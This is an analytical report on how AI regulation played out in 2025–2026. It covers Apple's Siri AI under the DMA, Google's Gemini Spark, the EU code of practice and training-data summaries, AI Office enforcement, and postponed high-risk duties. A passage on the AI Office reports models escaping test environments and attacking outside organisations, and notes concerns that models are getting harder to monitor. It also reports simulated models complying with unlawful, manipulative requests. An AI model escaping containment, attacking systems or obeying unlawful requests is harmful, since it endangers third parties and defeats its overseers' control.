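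The dispute was over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the European Commission reads as requiring Apple to give rival assistants the same access to the iPhone as Siri, with the user's consent. Apple and the Commission described their negotiations very differently.

| Question | Apple | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law stop the launch? | Yes, as regulators interpret it: any assistant could read private data and control other apps without essential protections | No, nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from introducing new products |
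| What did Apple propose? | A "Trusted System Agent", software that would give rival assistants safe access, phased in over 18 months | An 18-month exemption from the duty to give access |
| Why did the talks fail? | The Commission accepted none of Apple's proposals | Apple could not build a form of access that met EU privacy and security standards |

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) and BNN Bloomberg's *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations* (2026). Three weeks later, a Commission official said Apple had offered the Trusted System Agent as a general idea without a concrete proposal, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

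Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in Europe at once and open the iPhone to rivals over the following 18 months. Apple calls this a plan for complying and the Commission calls it an exemption, but both describe a period in which Siri AI would have had access that its competitors lacked. The Commission official thought this could entrench Apple's assistant for at least two years before others had a chance. Apple worries that a hijacked assistant with full access could steal passwords or alter files, which it says security researchers have already demonstrated with other AI systems.

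Regnier was right that the DMA doesn't forbid Siri AI, but it makes the launch conditional on something Apple did not want to do yet, and that can delay a product as effectively as a ban. The best evidence that the DMA mattered is that Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on the Mac and Vision Pro, where GDPR, the AI Act and any problems with translation or computing capacity would also apply. Apple ties its objection to the iPhone and iPad, which are the devices that miss out, along with the watch that depends on the phone.

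It is harder to judge how much compliance would have cost. Apple's decision leaves European iPhone owners with the old Siri, according to Brussels Signal's *No smart AI assistant on Apple in EU due to DMA regulations* (2026). That could lose Apple sales, so the company may have judged that complying would cost more. Apple may also have withheld Siri AI in the hope that the Commission would give way, even if it could afford to comply. The dispute did put pressure on EU officials, who received hundreds of emails from consumers blaming Brussels, according to MacRumors.

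Google's behaviour is evidence that compliance was possible. The Commission official told the Financial Times that Google had changed Android, its phone software, and that the Commission had responded with a formal consultation on how Google could comply. Android and the iPhone are built differently, so complying might still cost Apple more.

Apple had held products back from the EU before and later released them. European iPhones missed Apple Intelligence, the company's first set of AI features, in October 2024 and got it in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The Digital Markets Act (DMA) also delayed Live Translation, which interprets conversations through Apple's earphones, until a later software update, BGR's *iOS 26.2 Is Now Available* reported. The same update let people in Japan replace Siri with a rival assistant on the iPhone's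 side button, as a new Japanese law required. Apple did not extend that choice to other countries.

These precedents suggest that Siri AI will eventually reach European iPhones, but there are only two precedents, and Apple gave no timetable this time. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed this with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, on 30 June, and the Commission called the conversation "constructive". In early September, Siri AI was still due to be left out of iOS 27 at its EU launch.

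### Gemini Spark

Google's Gemini Spark carries out tasks, such as starting a flight booking, through the Chrome browser and the user's logged-in accounts. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 Google opened Spark to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. Google gave no reason for keeping it out of Europe.

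*Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Spark was still unavailable in Europe, although Google's new voice tools and image editor were available there. European subscribers were paying for the same plans without the feature Google advertised most.

Google renamed the feature Tasks and, on 3 December, added 184 markets to the six countries that already had it, again leaving out Europe. Josh Woodward, a Google vice-president, wrote that the company hoped to "enable it for Europe next". Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, attributes the gap to privacy regulations, but this is the journalist's inference, not Google's explanation.

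The July list of excluded places includes the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria, where neither the DMA nor the AI Act is law. An EU law can therefore explain the whole list only if Google treats neighbouring countries as one region and had a separate reason for Nigeria. Data protection law better explains the UK's exclusion, because the UK's rules resemble the EU's. The DMA may still have played a part, since Google was due, within weeks of Constantin's article, to let rival assistants on Android match its own.

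The cause could also be technical. Woodward credited the December expansion to new Gemini models, which suggests that Google had limited the feature to six countries at least partly because the older models weren't good enough. That wouldn't explain why 184 markets came before Europe. Spark also handles saved passwords and logged-in accounts, so lawyers might want more time to review it in any region with strict privacy rules. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, just as they can't tell why an audit is missing from a New York employer's website.

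### Predicted exits and observed delays

Despite Altman's warning, none of the four companies in GovAI's study had left the EU by May 2026, and every model they released publicly that year reached the EU on time.

Taylor Wessing's forecast of short delays came closest to what happened. Claude 3 Opus reached the web app in Europe ten weeks late, and Apple Intelligence arrived about six months late. The forecast was still too mild, because some models never arrived. Siri AI and Gemini Spark are still hard to classify as delays or withdrawals, because they could reach European phones in 2027 or Apple and Google could give up.

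People who warned that AI companies would leave Europe focused on the AI Act, but most of the trouble came from older laws. GDPR had applied since 2018, and by 2023 regulators were using it against chatbots. The DMA's demands on phone makers were specific enough to affect a particular feature. The AI Act placed no duties on makers of general-purpose models until August 2025. A forecaster in 2023 could have learned more by checking which regulators had opened cases than by reading the draft Act.

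Companies could also limit what they offered in Europe without leaving, though the warnings treated leaving as a choice about the whole market. Apple could keep one assistant off one kind of device and still sell phones, and Google could sell Europeans a subscription with one feature missing. This costs a company much less than closing a service. It resembles the response to GDPR, when local American newspapers blocked Europeans but larger publishers changed how they sold advertising. Companies that refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models also stayed on the market.

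Even so, the record does not rule out that the AI Act could drive a company out. The EU postponed the Act's heaviest duties before they applied, so nobody has seen how firms respond to them, and regulators have been able to enforce the Act against makers of general-purpose models for only four months. A new warning could be specific enough to check, such as a prediction that by the end of 2027 one of the four companies will remove a public model from the EU and name the AI Act as its reason.

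## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Since 2 August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU have had duties under the AI Act. They can show compliance by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission publishes the list of signatories, so predictions about who would sign are easy to check.

The duties fall on "providers", the companies that develop models and put them on the market. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, every provider must:

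- keep detailed technical documentation of the model;
- share information with regulators and with companies that build products on the model;
- comply with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used to train the model, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale dangers to public health or safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, this duty covers models whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Act does not specify how to assess the risks.

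Providers can meet most of these duties in private, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The training data summary has to be public, so it is the best evidence outsiders have. Models on the market before August 2025 don't need one until August 2027.

### What signing is worth

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and its Copyright chapter offers ways to set up a copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter describes how to manage systemic risks, so it is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

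A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act, but it must find another way to prove that it does. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, its enforcement of the Act against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

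The EU has a separate code on transparency about AI-generated content, with more than 180 signatories. That code covers different duties, so its signatory count doesn't measure support for the code on general-purpose models.

### Who people expected to sign, and who did

Most commentators made no firm prediction. In early July 2025, as the Commission held a last workshop to win support, CADE judged in *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* that the code's success would depend on whether large AI firms signed. On 10 July, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* that it was unclear which companies would sign, or how many.

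Some people also speculated that the EU would postpone the duties because the code and other guidance had come out late. Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025) reports that the duties began on schedule. The EU did later postpone its rules for high-risk systems.

Companies' own statements were better predictions. OpenAI announced that it would sign, while Google and Anthropic had not taken a position, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. On 18 July, Microsoft's president told Reuters that the company would probably sign, and Meta announced that it would not (Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025)). OpenAI and Microsoft signed and Meta did not, as they had indicated. Google and Anthropic also signed, as did Mistral, though it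 had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act.

These statements were more reliable than the threats to leave Europe, probably because signing required little of the firms, the decision was only weeks away, and the result would be public.

Manifold, a forecasting platform where people bet play money, had a question on which model providers would sign the code. Another Manifold question, *Will the US Government issue a statement criticising the Code of Practice*, raised the possibility that Washington would discourage American companies from signing. By 1 August, according to Bertuzzi, the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed anyway.

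Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only part of it, so at least four of the 26 were no longer on it. The list does not include reasons for their absence. There are no Chinese companies on it.

Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta would have to work out its own way to comply with the Act, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

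xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's list notes that xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

### What the companies published

Few companies published training data summaries in the first months, whether or not they had signed the code. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began, and Google and Mistral released new models later in 2025. None came with a meaningful summary, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), although OpenAI and Google had published very brief descriptions of their training data.

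In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web, model pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports for summaries. They began with six well-known providers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and found none, although four of the six had signed the whole code. They found four summaries elsewhere, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. Of these four, only Bria AI had signed the code. The researchers also found a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the official template but left out whole sections.

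A forecaster who expected signatories to publish on time would therefore have been wrong about most of the large companies. The AI Office had published the template only nine days before the duties began, and Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out the requirements. The companies also could not be fined for a year. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing in March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*.

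Far more summaries had appeared by the time enforcement began in August 2026. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August. By December the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the lab could find none.

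The approach of enforcement probably explains only part of the increase, because companies also released more models during the year and the lab kept searching. The 80 summaries come from only 28 companies and projects. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the summaries, some for older models such as Phi-1 that don't need one until 2027.

The lab grades each summary against up to 242 checks, some of them worth more than others. A check scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. The average scores become two letter grades. Transparency measures whether the information is clear and complete, and usefulness measures whether someone such as a copyright holder could find it, understand it and act on it. By December the lab had graded 64 summaries, including these:

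| Provider | Signed the code? | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Yes | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Google | Yes | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Yes | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Yes | 5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Yes | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Yes | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Swiss AI Initiative | No | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
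| Meta | No | 3 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | No | 4 | C | D to D+ |
| DeepSeek | No | 1 | D+ | D+ |

In August, the lab complained that no provider had named the websites its software collected text from, which the template asks for. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so a website owner could not check whether a model had learned from a particular page. The lab also objected that Google used one document for a whole family of models despite significant differences in how it had trained them. It concluded that most providers were "trying to box-tick their way out" of the duty.

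The grades do not fully support that conclusion. The lab treats optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclose more than they have to, so a summary could lose marks without breaking the law. The researchers also designed the checks themselves, and in the original study one of them graded each summary before another checked the result. Still, anyone can easily confirm that a list of websites is missing.

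### Whether refusing the code meant breaking the law

Meta refused to sign the code but has published three of the required summaries, which got the same grades as most of Anthropic's. Of the 28 providers in the tracker, 15 are not on the Commission's list for the Transparency chapter. One of them is xAI, which refused that chapter and has published two summaries. A provider's size seems to be a better guide to the quality of its summaries than whether it signed. Small European developers got the best grades, and large companies got mediocre ones whether or not they had signed.

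The lab found at least one summary from 13 of the 21 companies that signed the whole code. It found none from IBM, Almawave, ServiceNow or WRITER, but listed models from them that seemed to need one. The other four, AI Studio Delta, Dweve, LINAGORA and Open Hippo, appear on neither list under their own names, so they may have released nothing that the Act covers.

All 46 models on the December list of missing summaries come from signatories, 14 of them from Google. The list seems to cover signatories more thoroughly than other companies, so it does not show that signatories comply less often. In August the lab named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi as Chinese companies that had released new models, and it had found no summary from any of them, but none of them is on the December list.

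A missing summary is another case of null compliance. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not need to publish a separate one. The lab may also have missed some summaries, since it found several only by accident.

Outsiders can check compliance with only one of several duties, and on that duty, signing the code made little difference among the large companies. They can't compare the technical documentation that Meta and Google keep, or check whether xAI's copyright policy works.

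### Safety frameworks

If they follow the code, providers of the most advanced models must also write a safety and security framework describing how they manage systemic risks. Many companies had something similar before they signed. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced such a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year. California and New York have since included such frameworks in their laws.

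In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, partly by comparing them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not predict what the company would do or tell whether it had kept the commitment.

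Companies started writing the frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, not because of the code, but the code might make them more precise. It requires each provider to set out who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. In October 2026 the Commission published a detailed checklist for this requirement in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which describes the requirement as the part of the relevant commitment that most needs clarification. To measure the code's effect, researchers would have to score the same companies' frameworks again and compare them with those of companies that did not sign.

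Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even under a precise framework, providers decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and they don't have to disclose that these were choices.

### The AI Office's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able, through the AI Office, to demand documents, test models itself and require changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

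The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so it probably saw the requests directly. Some reports give 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

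Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions on:

- how they stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some providers received no such questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

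The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal questions. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The timing would fit a response to the requests, but the Commission has not said whether it wrote to those three.

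A company that ignores a request can face a fine, although Euractiv reported that the Commission would send a second request first. This is a much stronger start than New York City made with its hiring law, because the AI Office looked for companies that had published nothing, while New York officials reviewed only companies that had already published audits.

The AI Office's most serious inquiry so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the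 AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

The Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from campaign groups and researchers. The letter urged EU leaders to develop ways of checking companies' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves.

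*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. On the record, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose AI models by 6 December.

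The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Some legal experts doubt that the AI Office's powers cover such testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the experts are right, companies could keep some of their most dangerous work outside the Act without changing it, because they have not yet released the model.

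OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code and still faced scrutiny. This is weak evidence against the forecast that signatories would get easier treatment, because any company whose models hacked other organisations would probably have faced questions. Comparing how often signatories and non-signatories received the August requests would be a better test, but the Commission has not published the recipients.

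### How the models behave

Aithos, a European non-profit foundation, tested whether AI models would break European law when asked to. Mitchell (2026) reported the results on 1 June 2026 in *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says*. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, responding lawfully in about 54% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in about 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 10%, and the weakest of the 12 models in 7%.

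Aithos put each model in a simulated workplace where it could read emails, use software tools and deal with customers. The model then received a request it could not lawfully carry out. The 10 scenarios, based on GDPR and the AI Act, covered subjects such as manipulation, psychological profiling, guessing people's emotions and misusing personal data. In one, models steered a terminally ill user towards a 30-year financial product.

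Other AI models judged each response against the wording of the law, and lawyers and outside experts then spent more than 50 hours checking the findings. Aithos ran more than 3,000 tests, or roughly 25 for each of the 120 combinations of model and scenario. Fifty hours is about one minute per test, so the reviewers probably read only a sample closely. Aithos published all the transcripts, so others can check the judgements.

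The scores do not measure how often these models break the law in ordinary use, because every scenario contained an unlawful request. With about 250 tests per model, chance alone would move a score of 54% by about six points either way, much less than the gaps between the three named models. But those tests were 25 runs each of the 10 scenarios Aithos chose, and a different set of scenarios could change the ranking.

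A low score does not breach the code or the duties on model providers. The laws in the test mostly bind the businesses that build products on a model and the organisations that use those products. These businesses may add instructions, filters or human approval that the simulation lacked. A bank that uses Gemini might itself block the sale to the terminally ill customer, or it might rely on the model to refuse.

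The AI Accountability Lab found the Google summaries it graded slightly more useful than Anthropic's, but Google's model did far worse than Anthropic's in Aithos's simulations. The simulations test a model's conduct, which a training data summary was never meant to describe. Three named companies are also too few to establish a pattern.

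## Rules postponed before they applied: the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's AI Act

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, and Colorado replaced its AI Act, before any company had to comply with either. Some of the most detailed forecasts of what AI rules would cost and how many firms they would drive away were about the EU's high-risk duties.

### What the Commission expected the duties to cost

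A company that supplies a high-risk system must meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that this would cost between €100 million and €500 million a year by 2025. The calculation had four steps:

1. An average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.
2. Meeting the requirements costs the supplier at most about €10,000 per system, or €6,000 to €7,000 without the work that a careful company would do anyway. The Commission called this roughly 4% to 5% of the development cost.
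3. Companies will invest up to €65 billion in AI in the EU in 2025, so the cost would be about €3 billion if the law covered every system.
4. The law will cover 5% to 15% of systems, which reduces the cost to between €100 million and €500 million.

The 5% to 15% figure was an assumption made without a count. The Commission said it could not estimate the costs precisely because legislators had not yet decided which uses to list as high-risk. It reasoned only that high-risk uses would be the exception.

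The €10,000 also leaves out two large costs. One is €10,733 per system for accuracy and robustness, which the Commission excluded because companies have to make their products work anyway. The other is €7,764 for human oversight, which the organisation using the system pays. When the Commission proposed amending the Act in 2025, it conceded that several of its original estimates might be too low, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

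### Where €31 billion came from

A much larger forecast got more attention. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, July 2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, the think tank that had also criticised GDPR. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost for 2025 alone at €10.9 billion, more than 20 times the top of the Commission's range.

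Both forecasts drew on the same document, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Brussels think tank CEPS wrote it with two consultancies. Its tables are enough to rebuild the €31 billion:

1. Meeting all five requirements, including the two that the Commission left out of its €10,000, costs €29,277 per system. That is 17.2% of €170,000.
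2. A market research firm's forecast, of which the study gives the EU a 22% share, implies that Europeans would invest €182 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025.
3. 17.2% of €182 billion is €31.3 billion.

The study then subtracted work that companies would do without the law and assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk.

| Year | EU investment in AI (€bn) | Cost if every system pays in full (€bn) | Minus work companies would do anyway (€bn) | If 10% of systems are high-risk (€bn) |
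|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 2022 | 22.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 32.0 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.48 |
| 2024 | 46.0 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 2025 | 66.3 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 0.73 |
| Total | 182.0 | 31.3 | 24.2 | 2.4 |

So €31 billion would be the cost if the law covered every AI system in Europe, including spam filters and film recommendations, and no company already met its requirements. Mueller's figure for 2025 is slightly below the study's €11.4 billion, so his calculation may have differed in some detail, but the five-year totals match.

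The total depends most on the assumed share of systems the law covers. Lowering that share from 100% to 10% divides the total by ten. Using the study's slower forecast of market growth divides it by 2.3, and subtracting work that companies would do anyway divides it by 1.3.

In September 2021 the study's own researchers, in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act*, called the €31 billion figure "grossly exaggerated" for the same two reasons: most AI systems would not be high-risk, and the 17% applied only to companies starting from nothing. CEPS also noted that Mueller had cited the study as if it were the Commission's impact assessment.

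Mueller stood by his forecast, telling Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that the sectors containing high-risk uses made up as much as 35% of the European economy. CEPS also addressed this point, noting that the Act lists particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not software that draws up the timetable. Even if 35% of systems were high-risk, the study's method would give €8.5 billion, or €11 billion if companies did none of the work already, which is about a third of Mueller's forecast.

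Mueller's claim about small firms was better supported. He wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that he had probably added two of its figures together, but the study itself gives that total, €401,450, as the top of its range for a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it makes its products). Mueller mistakenly applied it to firms with up to 50 employees, for which the study gives €216,000 to €319,000.

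These sums are far above the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, mainly because the Commission did not count the cost of a quality management system. Its staff argued that most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That may be true of a medical device manufacturer, but it is much less likely to be true of a start-up with ten employees.

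### How many systems are high-risk

Mueller and his critics agreed that the total depended on the high-risk share. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, challenged the 10% figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* and asked for a substitute assessment. Meanwhile, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in industry, and its partners tried to measure the share.

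Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) came first and asked start-ups to classify themselves. In 2023, appliedAI's *AI Act* sorted 106 AI systems of the kind that companies use in departments such as accounting and marketing. The largest attempt, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used a language model and legal reviewers to classify German start-ups from their websites and product materials.

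| Source | What it covers | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | Assumption about all AI applications | 5% to 15% |
| Hub France IA, 2022 | 113 start-ups in six countries, classifying their own main product | 33% to 50% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems for company departments | 18%, or 58% if every unclear case is high-risk |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 559 German start-ups, classified by their riskiest use | 25.4% |

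All three studies put the share above the Commission's range, but they measured something different from what the Commission estimated. The start-ups surveyed in 2022 assessed themselves against a draft of the Act, and 35% of them had not looked into the Act before the survey.

The 2023 sample had roughly equal numbers of systems from each department. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and none of the 14 marketing and sales systems were, so the average high-risk share depends on how many systems of each kind companies use. The study also reports, based on discussions with EU institutions, that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk.

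The 2026 study concludes that the Commission's range "does not apply to German AI startups". Its headline figure can't establish that, because it counts start-ups while the Commission estimated a share of applications. The researchers found 2,451 uses among 628 start-ups, or about 3.9 each. At that rate, the 559 start-ups they could classify would have about 2,180 uses. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, about 6.5% of uses would be high-risk (142 ÷ 2,180), which is within the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%.

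A share of 25% would raise the study's five-year cost estimate from €2.4 billion to about €6 billion. The Commission's total left out some costs and was probably too low, but no plausible share would bring it near €31 billion.

### Start-ups that might stop or move

The summary of the 2022 survey also reports that 16% of the start-ups were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. The body of the survey puts the share at around 12%, or about 14 of the 113 companies, and reports that another 16% expected the Act to help their business. The 16% in the summary may be a mix-up of the two figures.

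In autumn 2022, 14 of the 113 start-ups surveyed were "considering" a move, which is not a forecast that 12% of start-ups would leave. The organisations behind the survey were campaigning for changes to the draft, and the start-ups knew that their answers might influence it. The survey could not show whether anyone left, so a better test would be to contact the same 113 companies again and find out where they are and what they make.

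The survey also covered 15 venture capital firms, which expected to find high-risk start-ups less attractive. But the 2026 study found no difference in private funding between high-risk start-ups and others, though its researchers caution that the result is purely descriptive. Investors may also have seen no reason to react to duties that had not started.

The study by CEPS and its partners reported that some smaller firms might avoid high-risk products, which would lower total compliance spending. Low spending in 2028 could therefore mean either that the duties were cheap to meet or that the firms facing the highest costs had dropped their products.

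### How the EU postponed the duties

Companies were meant to show that they met the high-risk requirements by following harmonised standards, detailed technical specifications from the European standards bodies. By mid-2025 these standards were running late. On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* reported that Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML were among the companies asking for a delay.

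The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). A reporter objected that the standards were not expected until summer 2026, when the duties were to begin. Regnier answered that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

Regnier also said that a package to simplify EU rules was coming later in the year. On 22 September a Commission director, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not under consideration, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

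Both denials were accurate if read narrowly. Regnier was describing the law as it stood, which the Commission cannot change without the Parliament and the member states. Volman ruled out a pause of the whole Act, and the proposal postponed only parts of it. But anyone who took the denials to mean that the high-risk duties would start in August 2026 was wrong. A forecaster who gave a postponement a 5% chance in July would have a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for one who said 50%. It was already public that the standards were late and the package was coming, so a forecast above 50% would have been reasonable.

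The Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to its confirmation that standards or other compliance tools were available. The duties would apply six months after that confirmation to systems in sensitive uses and twelve months after it to systems in regulated products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked for those two dates to be fixed start dates instead. The provisional agreement that the Parliament and the member states reached on 7 May 2026 used the same two dates.

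The AI omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for sensitive uses would have begun. Other parts of the Act went ahead on 2 August. Companies now have to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot, and they have to label deepfakes, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

Nobody can yet judge the forecasts of costs and relocation. CEPS and its partners assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, so their totals and Mueller's cover 2021 to 2025, when the high-risk duties did not yet apply. Taken literally, both totals were far too high, but forecasters estimate what a rule would cost if it applied, and the first full year in which the duties apply to sensitive uses will be 2028. Some companies will have spent money preparing for the draft rules, as many did before GDPR, but they have not yet paid for conformity assessments, the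 checks that a high-risk system needs before it goes on sale.

### Whether the delay was a repair or a reward

Supporters of the delay argued that the original timetable had become unworkable. The Commission's consultations found that member states had been slow to choose the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would assess products. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk only on 19 May 2026, less than eleven weeks before the original deadline. Companies trying to comply would have had to guess whether the duties covered them. Small-business groups and the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, also wanted the dates to depend on the standards.

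Opponents thought the EU was giving way to industry. Before the Commission published its proposal, civil society groups and trade unions asked it not to reopen the Act. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argued that the package went far beyond targeted changes. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical. Niestadt notes that not everyone accepted this.

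The Commission's own figures give the critics some support. It estimated that its proposal would save companies up to €429.5 million a year. Just over half of that, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure that their staff understand AI. The new timetable for high-risk systems accounts for between €68 million and €204 million. The missing standards are a good reason to postpone the high-risk duties, but they don't explain why companies needed relief from training their staff.

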